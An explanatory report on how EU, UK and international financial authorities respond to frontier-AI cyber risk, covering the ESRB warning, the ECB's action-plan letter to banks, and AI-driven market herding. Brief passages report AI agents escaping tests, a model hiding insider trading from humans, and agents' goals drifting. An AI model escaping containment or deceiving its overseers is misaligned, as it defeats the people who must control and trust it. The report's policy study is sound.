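The framework connects financial authorities with each other. Software makers, security companies and cybersecurity agencies are more likely than these authorities to know which flaw attackers are using and how to block them. The financial authorities can coordinate public statements and emergency lending without this knowledge, but they would struggle to say how long the disruption will last.

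The ESRB's recommendation, which required its addressees to act or explain why they hadn't, led to a framework that the EU had lacked. But they didn't announce the framework until July 2024, more than two and a half years after the ESRB adopted the recommendation. Frontier AI models change much more in that time than the procedures for a crisis call do.

### Rules for software makers

A bank can't write a patch for somebody else's product, so its security depends partly on what the law requires of the maker. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for the planning, design, development and maintenance of hardware and software sold in the EU. Makers must also deal with vulnerabilities throughout a product's life. A financial institution that puts such a product on the market must also comply, which could affect a bank that supplies its own card readers.

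The act becomes fully applicable in December 2027, about 17 months after the ESRB published its warning. The ESRB expects the most dangerous period to fall in the next few years, so banks will go through much of it before the main duties apply. The act as adopted in 2024 does require makers to start reporting earlier, from September 2026, any flaws in their products that attackers are already exploiting. These reports help authorities see attacks sooner but don't produce a patch.

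The act also has less effect on free software components. Volunteers who maintain software outside any business are largely exempt, with good reason, since many would otherwise give up. A company that builds their component into a product it sells is still responsible for that product.

### Rules for AI developers

The AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, applies to developers outside the EU if they offer a general-purpose model on the EU market. It has stricter rules for models it classifies as posing systemic risk. For the ESRB, it is therefore the EU law that applies most directly to companies such as Anthropic and OpenAI, which DORA's oversight doesn't yet cover.

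On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained powers to enforce these rules. It can evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the market and fine developers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%...* (August 2026).

The first major use of these powers may be the planned investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI over the AI agents that escaped from tests. By mid-October, the Commission had reportedly asked both companies how they contain and test their models. The investigations would address only part of the ESRB's concerns, since its July documents are about people misusing such models.

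Enforcement could also work against the ESRB's request for access. If the Commission barred a model from the EU market, European banks would lose a tool for finding flaws in their own systems, while attackers elsewhere could keep using it. A developer might also delay or skip the European release of its strongest cyber models to avoid the legal risk. Fines and orders to improve containment would harm European defenders less than a ban would.

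### What EU authorities have done since July

On the day of the warning, the three EU authorities for banking (EBA), insurance (EIOPA) and securities markets (ESMA) issued a joint statement, *The ESAs support ESRB warning on systemic cyber risks* (ESMA, 2026). They urged financial institutions to adapt their defences and invited national supervisors to take the new threat into account. They also said they were working with those supervisors to clarify what institutions should expect.

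A second statement, EIOPA's *ESA Statement on frontier AI models* (2026), followed on 31 July. It groups its proposed measures under prevention, detection and management. For a bank, this could mean removing unused access, watching for intruders who move at machine speed, and being ready to run payments from a clean backup. The authorities want supervisors across the EU to take a consistent approach. According to EIOPA (2026), institutions and supervisors should base their discussions on the statement.

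The three authorities are also more confident than the ESRB about the existing rules. PostTrade 360's *ESAs press financial firms to get ahead of frontier AI's cyber risks* reports that they consider DORA and the AI Act still fit for purpose. The ESRB writes that no fully effective mitigation framework exists. Both can be right, because DORA's requirements may be clear enough for each bank, yet the system could still fail if many banks were hit at once through a component that none of them controls. The three authorities recognise that danger too, and warned that disruptions lasting several days or affecting several institutions could spread to the wider economy, according to Cyprus Mail's *EU watchdogs urge tougher AI cyber risk controls for financial sector* (2026).

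The Commission published its Action Plan on Cybersecurity and Artificial Intelligence on 7 July, the same day as the ESRB's warning. The plan aims to strengthen cybersecurity and resilience across the EU, not only in finance. Member states coordinate how they apply the AI Act through the AI Board. The board's agenda on 17 September included the plan and the Commission's enforcement work, according to The Watcher Post's *AI Board, focus su AI Act e cybersecurity* (2026).

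It is hard to tell how much of this the warning caused. The action plan and the ECB's letter to banks came out on the same day as the warning, so work on them must have begun earlier. The statement of 31 July builds on the action plan and the ECB's letter as well as the warning, according to A&O Shearman's *ESAs statement on mitigating ICT risks from frontier AI models* (2026). Many of the authorities involved sit on the ESRB's General Board, so the warning probably reflects a policy they were already adopting as much as it shaped one.

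In their autumn risk update, the three authorities named emerging technologies as a key vulnerability of the EU financial system, alongside external dependencies and private credit (loans from investment funds and other non-bank lenders), according to EBA's *ESAs call for vigilance over external dependencies* (2026). The Brussels Times' *Europe's banks bet on AI, but regulators warn of mounting risks* (2026) reports a speech in which Christine Lagarde, who chairs the ESRB, said that the growth of AI was testing regulators' ability to monitor risks that build up across many institutions. The ESRB made the same point about the capability of authorities, and it also applies to the board's quarterly reviews.

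According to the ESRB, the General Board had also pointed out at its June meeting that several shocks at once could seriously threaten financial stability. iefimerida's 4 December report of a "triple shock" suggests that the board was still worried about this combination.

### The Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board

British authorities had acted earlier. In a joint statement on 15 May, the Treasury, the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority said that frontier models were "already exceeding what a skilled practitioner could achieve" in cyber work, faster and at lower cost, according to Insurance Journal's *UK Firms Should Take Steps to Limit Risks From Frontier AI Models* (2026). The ESRB went a little further in its warning, comparing the models with leading human experts. dig.watch's *UK authorities issue guidance on frontier AI cyber risks in finance* reports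 that the British authorities asked firms to strengthen their governance and handling of vulnerabilities.

In its July 2026 Financial Stability Report, the Bank of England raised the need for faster patching, according to PYMNTS. That point is more concrete than the "Implications" part of the ESRB's warning, which doesn't mention patching, although the ESRB describes the problem at length elsewhere. British regulators returned to the subject in November, when they published practices for dealing with the shorter time AI leaves between the discovery of a flaw and an attack. These practices are not binding, according to Financial News' *UK regulators warn AI is shrinking the time firms have to patch* (2026).

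The law firm Osborne Clarke describes the British approach as more collaborative and less prescriptive than the EU's. This comparison holds for the ECB, which gave banks a deadline, but the ESRB's warning by itself is no more prescriptive than the British statements.

The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators from the G20 and other major financial centres, reached a similar view in August. *AI-driven cyber attacks are now the top risk to the financial system* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports on a letter from the FSB's chair, Andrew Bailey, to G20 finance ministers. Bailey ranked AI-driven cyber attacks above every other threat to financial stability because AI changes the speed, scale and economics of an attack. The ESRB's own list from 2020 had intent instead of economics.

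The FSB can't force anyone to act either, but its letter went to governments the ESRB cannot address, including those of the United States and China, where most leading AI developers are based. Bailey is also Governor of the Bank of England, so the Bank's agreement with the FSB is weaker evidence of the danger than if the two had reached their views separately.

### The call for "quick and dirty" answers

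The ESRB set no deadlines and asked nothing about software makers, which are both weak points of the warning. On 3 December, Clancy reported calls for "quick and dirty" answers and for action on poor patching by large technology companies, which relate to both weaknesses.

There is a good case for acting quickly. CISA issued its order to US federal agencies, which sets a three-day deadline for the most dangerous flaws, only about two months after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. A rough rule like this may prevent more harm now than a carefully designed one would in 2028. The ESRB cannot issue such an order, but some of its members supervise banks and can.

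General wording also has advantages. The two models the ESRB named in July already have stronger successors, so a rule written around them would be out of date. The ESRB's members also do very different work. One runs a settlement system and another supervises insurers, so few technical targets would suit both.

A strict patching deadline could cause the kind of failure it is supposed to prevent. If every bank had to install the same patch within three days and the patch was faulty, their systems would fail together, much as computers did in the CrowdStrike outage. A safer rule would let banks install a patch in stages, or block attacks by other means until they have tested it.

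These arguments against uniform technical rules don't explain why the ESRB set no deadline for the authorities themselves. It could have asked each supervisor to report by the end of 2026 how long its institutions take to repair critical flaws in systems exposed to the internet, and how many have practised restoring their payment systems from backups. Neither question depends on a particular AI model, and the General Board could have compared the answers from one quarter to the next.

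Only a recommendation could have required the authorities to answer such a request. Some members may have been willing to publish a warning but not to accept a duty to report on themselves.

Authorities can already act on poor patching to some extent through DORA's oversight of critical technology suppliers. A quick first step would be to ask each supplier how long critical flaws in its products stay unfixed after someone reports them. Large numbers of fixes, such as Microsoft's in 2026, don't show this, because a company can fix thousands of flaws and still leave the worst ones unfixed for months.

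## What the ECB asked banks to do by 31 October 2026

On 7 July 2026, the day the ESRB published its warning, the European Central Bank (ECB) wrote to the chief executives of all significant institutions, the banks it supervises. It asked each bank for a plan to defend against AI-assisted attacks by 31 October. The ESRB's warning set no deadline. On 7 December the ECB was still assessing the plans.

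Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, made the request in letter SSM-2026-0301, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). The letter went to 110 banks, including Deutsche Bank, BNP Paribas and Santander, according to *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (Euronews, 2026). It also covers the European units of JPMorganChase, Goldman Sachs, Citi and Morgan Stanley (Pape, *ECB tells banks*, 2026). Some recipients therefore belong to groups that reportedly had access to Mythos from the spring, while others had none.

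Banks had reason to expect the letter. The ECB had already made operational resilience and technology one of its two supervisory priorities for 2026 to 2028. In a May interview, Frank Elderson, the Supervisory Board's vice-chair, told banks not to wait for access to Mythos, and the ECB met banks later that month to discuss the threat. The ECB speech *Strengthening operational resilience for the age of AI* (2026) followed on 3 June.

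### What the plans had to cover

Each plan had to set out concrete measures, the resources for them, who was responsible and when the work would be finished. The October deadline was for the plan, not the repairs.

In an annex, Buch lists six areas that every plan should cover, four for the short term and two for longer-term, structural changes. The measures under each area are suggestions, so banks can choose others. The examples below are invented.

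The first area is exposed systems, which outsiders can reach from the internet or through a supplier's connection. Suppose a bank's records list 400 of them, but a scan finds 460. The extra 60 include a website for a marketing campaign that ended years ago and a remote connection for a former supplier. The bank would switch off the ones it no longer needs and record the rest, along with the open source components they contain. When another flaw like the ones in PHP became public, the bank could look up the affected servers instead of searching for them.

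The second is patching at scale. Suppose a bank's committee approves all system changes on Tuesdays, so a critical patch released on a Wednesday has to wait six days. The bank would need a faster procedure for urgent fixes. A manager on duty could approve the patch, and technicians could install it on two of 20 web servers, then on the other 18 that evening if nothing breaks. The bank might also have to renegotiate a contract that gives its hosting company 30 days to install critical patches.

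Buch wants rapid repairs "while maintaining operational stability", but sets no maximum time for a patch and no acceptable number of outages, so each bank has to decide how much stability to risk for speed.

The third area is monitoring and AI-assisted defence. Suppose a program that normally reads 200 customer records an hour reads 50,000 one night. If staff only check the logs the next morning, the data will already have been stolen. With an automatic alert, they could block the program within minutes.

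Under this heading, Buch suggests only better monitoring of logs, network traffic and other signs of an attack. Buch brings up AI tools elsewhere in the annex, with the condition that people oversee them. Buch does not mention access to frontier models, so a bank without Mythos has to plan with the tools it can get.

The fourth area covers governance, funding, training and suppliers. Suppose a bank's technology staff can make 200 system changes a month and currently install 40 critical fixes and add 150 new features. If critical fixes rise to 120, they have time for only 80 features, so the board has to hire more people or postpone 70 features a month. The board should also set limits that supervisors can check, such as how many critical flaws may stay open for more than a week.

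A bank should also find out whether its suppliers can cope with faster patching. If a supplier can't, the bank may need to add protection around that supplier's product or switch to another supplier.

The fifth area, and the first structural one, is layered defence and the replacement of old technology. Buch advises banks to assume that attackers will get past their outer defences. An intruder who gets into a bank's open network of 2,000 servers, for example, can try to attack all of them. If the bank divides the network into 40 zones of 50 servers, the intruder has to get past another barrier to leave the first zone, and each attempt gives the monitoring staff a chance to notice.

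Faster patching doesn't help with old servers whose makers no longer issue patches. Replacing the software that keeps customers' accounts can take years, so Buch accepts additional controls where replacement isn't feasible. For instance, a bank could allow only two specified machines to connect to an old server.

The last area is recovery, crisis management and information sharing. Copying data to a second site every few minutes protects a bank against a fire, but if an attacker deletes the account balances, the system copies the deletion too. The bank would need backups that nobody can change from its main network, and it would have to practise rebuilding its systems from them.

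Buch suggests exercises that simulate very fast attacks, widespread break-ins through zero-day flaws, and failures at cloud companies or other suppliers. Banks should also share information about attacks through trusted channels. A bank that discovers attackers using a flaw in a payment product could then warn the product's other users the same day.

Buch refers banks to 13 documents from cybersecurity agencies, financial authorities and industry groups for further guidance. Only two come from EU bodies. Five, including the NCSC's advice on the "patch wave", come from Britain, which is outside the ECB's supervision.

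Buch also suggests that banks consider whether their lending policies still reflect the risks. The letter doesn't explain this, but a bank might ask whether a borrower could keep repaying its loan if an attack stopped production at its factory. The Banco de España had warned of a similar danger.

### How the ECB follows up

Each bank sends its plan to its Joint Supervisory Team, which includes EU and national supervisors, according to MLex's *Big banks should submit AI cybersecurity action plan by Oct. 31* (2026). The team discusses the plan with the bank and monitors its progress. The ECB also compares all the plans and shares its conclusions with the banks.

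By comparing the plans, supervisors can see things that the team for a single bank would miss. If 80 banks plan to patch exposed systems within three days and 30 allow a month, supervisors can ask those 30 why they need so long. If 60 plans rely on the same security company, the ECB has found a common exposure. However, the letter sets no standard format or measures for the plans, which could make them hard to compare. The plans also describe what banks intend to do, so supervisors will need tests and inspections to check whether the banks have done it.

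The letter specifies no penalty for a weak plan, but the ECB can use its existing powers. Buch tells banks to deal "without delay" with relevant weaknesses that supervisors found in earlier inspections, reviews and the 2024 stress test. In its 2025 supervisory review, the ECB reported using legally binding measures against severe weaknesses and said it was ready to take enforcement measures if banks did not fix long-standing ones.

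If supervisors told a bank in 2024 that its backups were incomplete, the bank should now put that repair near the top of its plan. If it keeps missing its own deadlines, the ECB can make the repair legally binding and then enforce it, so the old finding may put more pressure on the bank than the new plan does.

The ECB also reduced some of the banks' other work. It moved the deadline for its annual IT Risk Questionnaire from September 2026 to February 2027, and will consider case by case whether to adjust inspections and other reviews. Banks may also get more time to fix earlier problems outside the six areas if fixing them would take up much of their technology risk staff's time.

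This exchange is sensible because the same specialists would often have to both answer the questionnaire and write the plan. But the ECB will get its yearly technology data five months late, while the threat is changing quickly. Until then, it will have to rely more on the banks' own plans.

### Whether the ECB and the ESRB disagree

The ECB's letter sounds calmer than the ESRB's documents. Buch writes that the new models "do not introduce entirely new risks" but greatly increase the speed and scale of existing ones, and that DORA's requirements remain valid. The ESRB, by contrast, describes a "paradigm shift" and frameworks under strain. Central Banking's *ECB tells banks to plan for AI-related collapse in cyber defences* summarises the ESRB's view as a potential collapse of defences, with response times falling from days to minutes.

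Despite this apparent disagreement, the ECB and the ESRB mostly agree. Buch also writes of "pivotal changes" and a long-term shift, and presents the ECB's demands as consistent with the ESRB's warning. The ESRB also emphasises that AI increases the speed and scale of attacks. Christine Lagarde heads both institutions. By November, an ECB study had also concluded that AI could favour attackers, EconoTimes reported.

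The difference comes mainly from their tasks. To a supervisor of individual banks, a stolen password or an unpatched server is a familiar problem, even if it now leads to a break-in within hours. The ESRB looks at what happens when many banks have that problem in the same week, which can create a new kind of risk to the financial system.

The ECB also has a practical reason to defend DORA. It bases its demands on banks on that law, so it would weaken its case if it told them the rules no longer worked.

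Even if all 110 banks had excellent plans, shared software would still pose a danger, because the letter can't require software companies to issue patches sooner.

### How prepared the banks were

In the ECB's 2024 cyber stress test of 109 banks, the simulated attack damaged the databases of each bank's core systems. All the banks had to describe how they would respond and recover. A group of 28 also had to carry out a recovery test and receive a visit from supervisors. The ECB concluded that July that banks had response and recovery plans but still needed to improve them.

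For the other 81 banks, the evidence came mostly from what they reported, and flaws in a recovery plan may not show until someone tries to use it. The ECB also ran the test two years before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. The results provide little evidence of how banks would handle repeated attacks, in which a bank might have to rebuild its systems while defending against another intruder.

In June 2026, the three EU authorities for banking, insurance and securities markets reported relatively few cybersecurity incidents under DORA, which suggested that defences were working well, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (2026). But banks' weakest area in the ECB's 2025 supervisory review was operational and technology risk, with shortcomings in cybersecurity, outsourcing and business continuity, according to Management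 Solutions' *Supervisory Priorities for 2026*.

Walker reported that the 2026 review, published on 19 November, found cyber and technology deficiencies at 92% of lenders and poor scores at nearly three-quarters. If the review covered the same 110 banks as the letter, about 101 had deficiencies. The poor scores are more worrying than the deficiencies, because a bank with only minor deficiencies would be unlikely to score poorly.

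These figures are better read as a starting point than as evidence that the action plans failed. The ECB published the review 19 days after the plans were due, far too soon for a bank to replace old systems or divide up its network. If the share of banks with poor scores is still close to three-quarters in the 2027 review, there will be more reason to doubt the plans, though supervisors may also find more problems because they are looking harder.

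In the same review, the ECB (2026) kept capital requirements broadly stable for 2027, despite the widespread deficiencies. Capital can absorb the losses from an attack but can't restore deleted accounts, so the ECB has good reason to focus on getting banks to fix the deficiencies.

### What has happened to the plans

The ECB has given two brief updates since the deadline. Its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026), prepared for euro area finance ministers on 9 November, said the ECB was assessing the plans and intended to identify areas for improvement and share good practices with the industry. On 7 December Buch said the assessment was continuing, according to EconoTimes' *ECB Reviews Euro-Area Banks' Plans for Frontier AI Cyber Risks* (2026).

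Neither update gives the number of banks that met the deadline, the number of plans that fell short or the cost of the measures. Five weeks is a short time to compare about 110 plans, so the lack of results does not indicate a problem. But AI-assisted attacks in Britain had already been rising since September, and the PHP flaws became public 11 days before the plans were due.

Some banks are already changing their priorities. HSBC is putting nonmandatory system changes on hold so that its technology teams can work on security, EconoTimes reported on 4 December. The bank acted amid warnings about both AI and threats to encryption. Nothing public connects the decision with the ECB's letter, but it is the kind of choice Buch asks boards to make. (Buch also tells banks to start preparing for quantum computers that could break today's encryption, and promises a separate letter about them.)

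The ECB plans to share its conclusions with the banks, but hasn't promised to publish them. It has good reason to keep details of weaknesses secret. It could still publish totals that wouldn't help attackers, so that outsiders could judge whether the letter made a difference.

### Who did not receive the letter

The significant institutions hold more than four-fifths of euro area banking assets, but they are a small minority of Europe's financial firms.

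| Outside the letter | Who mainly supervises or oversees them |
|---|---|
| Smaller euro area banks | National authorities, such as BaFin in Germany |
| Banks in EU countries outside the ECB's supervision, such as Poland and Sweden | National authorities |
| Insurers, investment funds and crypto firms | Mostly national authorities |
| Payment, clearing and settlement systems | Central banks and market authorities |

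Foreign units of a euro area bank may still benefit from the letter, because a group-wide plan can include them. Most of the other firms must comply with DORA anyway. The July statement by the three EU authorities also covers the wider financial sector, as Cyprus Mail reported, but it does not require firms to submit a plan by a set date.

The law firm A&O Shearman expects BaFin and other national authorities to make similar demands of smaller banks. BaFin has already warned about AI-assisted attacks and assigned more staff and other resources to cyber supervision. A&O Shearman advises all institutions, including those the letter does not cover, to check their defences against the six areas.

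If a national authority sent the same letter to small banks, one with a technology team of five would find it hard to comply. The authority could instead ask small banks for a few basic measures, such as closing unused connections and testing backups, and ask their shared technology suppliers to do the rest. Many small banks buy most of their systems from the same few companies, so one improvement at a supplier could protect all of its customers.

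These gaps matter because many of the first targets in both the mildest and most severe ESRB scenarios are firms that were not required to send the ECB a plan.

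## The ESRB's December 2025 report and other European work on AI in finance

The ESRB's July documents and the ECB's letter deal with one danger from AI, its use in cyberattacks. European authorities had been studying a wider set of dangers since at least 2024, including trading programs that all sell at once and banks that trust AI too much. The ESRB published the fullest account on 4 December 2025. That report lists 11 features of AI that could threaten the financial system, with malicious use seventh.

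### What ECB staff expected in 2024

*The rise of artificial intelligence* (Leitner, Singh and colleagues, May 2024) appeared in the ECB's twice-yearly stability review. It names two conditions under which one bank's problem with AI becomes a problem for the whole system: many institutions use AI for much of their work, and few companies supply it.

Suppose 10 of 100 banks use AI, each from a different supplier. A fault at one supplier then affects one bank. If 90 banks use AI and 60 of them buy it from the same company, a fault at that company affects 60 banks.

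Leitner and colleagues expected three kinds of harm if both conditions held. Firms using similar models might make the same mistakes and trade alike (herding). Banks that replaced staff with AI might become more vulnerable to breakdowns and cyberattacks. Large banks, which can more easily afford the technology and already have the data, might grow until they were too big to be allowed to fail. The ECB staff also thought attackers could retrain a harmless model for cyberattacks, market manipulation or fake videos that damage confidence in a bank. They called discussion of all these effects "largely based on conjecture".

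The first condition is now much closer to being met. In a European Banking Authority survey from spring 2023, most of the 85 banks neither used AI nor planned to use it soon. The Brussels Times reported that by autumn 2026 nearly nine in ten significant institutions used generative AI, which produces text, images or code. The two figures cover different banks and different kinds of AI, and the second includes banks whose staff only use a chatbot to draft letters. Christine Lagarde said that most current uses involve limited autonomy.

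### Who wrote the December report

The December report, *Artificial intelligence and systemic risk*, appeared in a series from the ESRB's Advisory Scientific Committee, a group of outside experts. In it, Cecchetti, Lumsdaine and colleagues (2025) give their own analysis and proposals, which do not bind anyone. Unlike the July warning, the report is not a decision of the General Board, but three of the committee's experts vote on the board and can bring the committee's ideas to it.

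### Five weaknesses that AI can make worse

Cecchetti and colleagues start with five weaknesses that finance had long before AI:

- Liquidity mismatch: a bank lends money for years but lets depositors withdraw theirs at any time. Most depositors never check whether the bank is sound, until some news makes them doubt it and they all want their money at once.
- Common exposure: many institutions can lose money from the same event, such as a wave of mortgage defaults.
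- Interconnectedness: one institution's failure causes losses at those that lent to it, and then at their lenders.
- Lack of substitutes: few companies provide a service that everyone needs. The authors' examples include card networks and the CrowdStrike outage, which they misdate to July 2025.
- Leverage: investors who buy with borrowed money have to sell when prices fall, which pushes prices down further.

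The report then examines how each feature of AI affects these weaknesses. The ESRB's press release, *Advisory Scientific Committee publishes report on artificial intelligence and systemic risk* (2025), highlights five features that might "significantly amplify" systemic risk.

The first is the difficulty of monitoring AI, which affects all five weaknesses. A bank may not know whether a model works as intended, and a supervisor may not know which firms depend on it. If a fund's adviser buys forecasts from a company that uses the same AI model as the fund's bank, the fund, the bank and their supervisors could all miss the connection until the model fails.

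The second is concentration. Few companies can enter the market because training a leading model is so expensive. Cecchetti and colleagues put the hardware and energy for ChatGPT 4 at more than $100 million. Many firms therefore depend on each provider, and switching may be expensive if a provider gets into trouble. Providers also choose how their models treat risk, and they may care less about financial stability than a central bank would.

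The third feature, the similarity of models, can lead firms to hold the same assets and sell them together.

The fourth is excessive trust. When a model predicts well in good years, users come to trust it and start relying on it for untested tasks. Its data may contain few crises, so it can underestimate the chance of one. The paper cites a 2024 study by Klingbeil and colleagues in which people followed AI advice even when it contradicted other information they had and went against their own interests. Other research suggests that people quickly abandon an algorithm once they see it make a mistake. Firms could therefore build up similar risks for years and then all try to shed them at about the same time.

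The fifth is speed. AI can shorten the time between news and the trades that follow, which leaves people less time to notice and stop a mistake.

The executive summary lists the 11 features "in order of importance", but the order mainly reflects how many of the five weaknesses each feature affects. Concentration and the similarity of models each affect four. Cecchetti and colleagues point out that a feature affecting two weaknesses could be more dangerous than one affecting four. The seventh-place ranking of malicious use is therefore a poor guide to how much harm it could do. The authors expected AI to give attackers weapons that are more powerful, harder to detect and quicker to use, including against payment systems, but they devoted only a few sentences to this.

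### How similar models deepen a price fall

In this invented example, ten funds each own ten million bonds issued by the same company. A bond costs €100, and the price falls by €1 for every million bonds the funds sell on net. One morning a news report suggests the company is in trouble.

If the funds use different models, they get different assessments of the report. Three funds sell a million bonds each, two buy a million each because their models classify the report as exaggerated, and five wait. Net sales are one million bonds, so the price falls to €99.

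If all ten funds use the same model, each sells a million bonds. None of them buys, and the price falls to €90. To limit losses, the model also has each fund sell another half a million bonds if the price drops below €95. All ten do, and their sales push the price down to €85.

| | Different models | Same model |
|---|---|---|
| Funds that sell at first | 3 | 10 |
| Funds that buy at first | 2 | 0 |
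| Net sales in the first round | 1 million bonds | 10 million bonds |
| Price after the first round | €99 | €90 |
| Further sales under the loss rule | None | 5 million bonds |
| Final price | €99 | €85 |

The news is the same in both cases, but the price falls 15 times as far when the funds share a model.

Leverage can pass the loss on to banks. Suppose another investor owns €100 million of these bonds, bought with €10 million of its own money and a €90 million bank loan. At €99 a bond, the investor has lost €1 million and can still repay the bank. At €85 it has lost €15 million, which wipes out its own money and leaves it unable to repay €5 million of the loan. The bank would probably demand its money back well before then and force the investor to sell, which would lower the price further. If the news report turns out to be false, the price may recover, but an investor who had to sell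 at €85 doesn't get the money back.

The example leaves out buyers from outside the group. In a real market, some of them would see a sound bond at €85 as a bargain. Flash crashes are sudden price falls that fast trading programs help cause. Cecchetti and colleagues write that prices have usually recovered quickly after these crashes and that only a few institutions suffered. A recovery is less likely if the outside buyers also use the same model.

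Funds that use the same model can also make different decisions. A pension fund that can wait 20 years may give the model different instructions from a hedge fund that reports every month. AI models can also give different answers to the same question, but this does less to stop funds from acting alike. If the model recommends selling eight times out of ten, about eight in ten funds will still sell.

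Cecchetti and colleagues give no measurements of how similar real trading models' decisions are. They accept that herding is older than AI, since risk managers learn from the same textbooks and four companies supply more than half of the market for financial risk management systems. Some economists expect AI to make markets more efficient because it processes information better than people do. Cecchetti and colleagues reply that this argument assumes perfect markets, which do not exist.

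### What the committee proposed

The authors recommend a mix of competition policy, consumer protection and changes to prudential rules, the rules that keep financial institutions safe. They think that existing prudential tools will probably be sufficient once authorities adjust them:

- Capital rules should allow for more frequent and more sophisticated cyberattacks. Supervisors could also demand extra capital from a bank that uses AI carelessly.
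- Liquidity rules may need to allow for faster withdrawals. Suppose a bank has €10 billion in deposits and the rules assume that 5% would leave in a bad month. The bank needs €500 million in assets it can sell quickly. If authorities raised the assumption to 10%, it would need €1 billion.
- Central banks may have to lend faster and to more kinds of institution. They might even use AI to manage this lending at speeds that people can't match.
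- Exchanges may need more circuit breakers, which stop trading when a price moves too far.
- Regulators should review the rules on insider trading, which were written for people. In one experiment, an AI model traded on inside information and then hid this from the humans it dealt with.
- Funds and insurers could label products that depend on AI, so that customers know what they are buying.

A circuit breaker would help in the bond example. If the exchange stopped trading at €95, the funds would have sold five million bonds, with five million still to sell. Their staff could check the news report and, if it was false, cancel the remaining orders before the loss rule took effect. If the report was true, the selling would resume after the break. Circuit breakers can also make prices swing more as prices approach the limit, according to research the authors cite.

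Two further proposals would make AI riskier for the companies that supply or use it. "Skin-in-the-game" requirements would make AI providers bear some of the losses their products cause. "Level of sophistication" requirements would make a financial institution show that it understands the AI it uses, much as bank managers already have to show they are fit for their jobs.

The second requirement would be easier to introduce, because supervisors already have power over financial institutions. EU financial stability authorities can't regulate AI providers, as Cecchetti and colleagues acknowledge, and most providers are based outside the EU. A skin-in-the-game rule would therefore need action from other lawmakers, and clearer law on who is responsible when AI causes harm.

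The authors also want supervisors to have more specialists and better computers, and ideally to build AI systems of their own. They warn that supervisors who use today's conventional tools on advanced AI will be "blind to emerging risks". National authorities could share the cost, since a small country's supervisor would struggle to hire the same specialists as a large bank.

Cecchetti and colleagues offer a list of options more than a plan, and don't say how much extra capital banks should hold or when a trading halt should begin. They also write that concentration, similar models and more cyberattacks may require fundamental changes beyond the current prudential rules, which is hard to reconcile with their view that existing tools will probably be enough.

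### What changed between December and July

In July the ESRB cited its own cyber reports from 2020 and 2022, but not the December report. The two sets of documents still have several subjects in common:

| Subject | December 2025 report | July 2026 warning and note |
|---|---|---|
| Concentration | A few AI providers become hubs, and firms take similar risks | A few AI providers, cloud companies and software components expose many firms to the same attack |
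| Speed | Faster trading and withdrawals | Faster discovery and use of software flaws |
| Malicious use | One of 11 features, covering fraud, manipulation and cyberattacks | The main subject, limited to cyberattacks |
| Herding in markets | A major concern | Absent |
| Excessive trust in AI | A major concern | Absent |
| Opacity | AI is hard to explain, and people can use it to hide things | Mostly absent, but firms may not know where they use AI |
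| Patching | Absent | A major concern |
| Access to AI | New providers struggle to enter the market | European institutions may not get the strongest models |
| Geopolitics | A brief concern about tensions and sovereignty | A major concern, because foreign governments can restrict access |
| Main remedies | Adjusted capital, liquidity and trading rules, and better supervision | Stronger cyber defences, tests and coordination |

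The remedy often changed even where the subject stayed the same. For example, a circuit breaker that slows down a market can't slow down an attacker who is writing an exploit.

The biggest reversal concerns banks' use of AI. In December the committee's experts feared that financial institutions would rely on AI too much, whereas in July the ESRB feared that European institutions would have too little access to the best models. A bank can have both problems if, for example, it gives a chatbot too much influence over its investments while its security team lacks a model good enough to search its software for flaws.

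The ESRB still touches on opacity in the note. It writes that poor visibility of AI inside a bank could also make it harder for suppliers, supervisors and the police to respond to an incident. If a bank doesn't know that its customer service system contains an AI agent, for example, it can't tell investigators what data the agent could access.

### Why the focus narrowed

The ESRB has not explained why it left herding and excessive trust out of the July documents. The most likely reason is the arrival of Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026, four months after the December report. In the warning, the ESRB calls the new models an "inflection point" and writes that authorities must address the risks "without delay". It describes no similar jump in AI's ability to trade or lend.

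The two publications also had different purposes. A scientific committee can explore dangers that may never materialise, and Cecchetti and colleagues included the possibility of AI becoming self-aware. The General Board wants authorities to act on its warnings. It also had more existing measures to build on for cyber risk, namely DORA, threat-led testing and a crisis framework.

Cecchetti and colleagues cautioned that the uses of AI that get attention may not be the ones most likely to create systemic risk. In December 2025 this could have applied to chatbots. Since the July 2026 warning, it could also apply to cyberattacks, if attention to them distracts authorities from dangers that develop more slowly.

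### AI agents in trading

In the week before the ESRB published its warning, central bankers at the ECB's annual conference in Sintra, Portugal, were still discussing AI's effects on markets, jobs and bank lending as well as security, according to Reuters' *Analysis-AI hopes and fears dominate global central bank meet* (2026).

One of the speakers was Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England. On 30 June, in *Agents of change*, Breeden (2026) described how AI agents, which pursue a goal through a series of actions with little human direction, could plan and carry out trading strategies. She said that trading firms for now use autonomous AI mostly for less risky work such as research, but that this could change quickly.

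Breeden was mainly concerned that agents might react alike to the same events, as in the bond example, and make price swings larger when markets are already under stress. An agent's goals could also drift away from what its owner or the public wants. For instance, if a fund told its agent to limit losses, the agent might learn to sell at the first bad headline, before other funds can.

The Bank of England is working with Germany's Bundesbank and the Bank for International Settlements, which serves central banks, to test which design features lead AI agents to herd when they trade in a simulated market. Such experiments could start to supply the measurements missing from the December report. However, simulated agents don't risk real money, and real firms would keep changing their agents.

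Breeden suggested that designers could build public goals into an agent's instructions, and that authorities could require "kill switches" that limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty models cause a crash. Breeden doubted that a person could realistically check everything an agent does, and said that current rules were not written with autonomous agents in mind.

A kill switch can also cause harm. If it stopped all trading in the bonds, a fund that needed cash to repay its customers couldn't sell any. Authorities would have to decide in advance who could use the switch and when trading would restart.

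Lagarde returned to the subject on 1 October 2026 in a speech at an ESRB conference, *Where AI risks meet* (2026). The Turkish news agency Anadolu Ajansı reports in *ECB Başkanı Christine Lagarde’dan yapay zeka uyarısı* that she saw three main dangers, in financial markets, cyber resilience and geopolitics. In markets, AI agents that act without human control could amplify shocks and distort or manipulate prices. The Brussels Times reports that agents are beginning to take on more discretion in trading strategies and in finding weaknesses in the systems that trading depends on.

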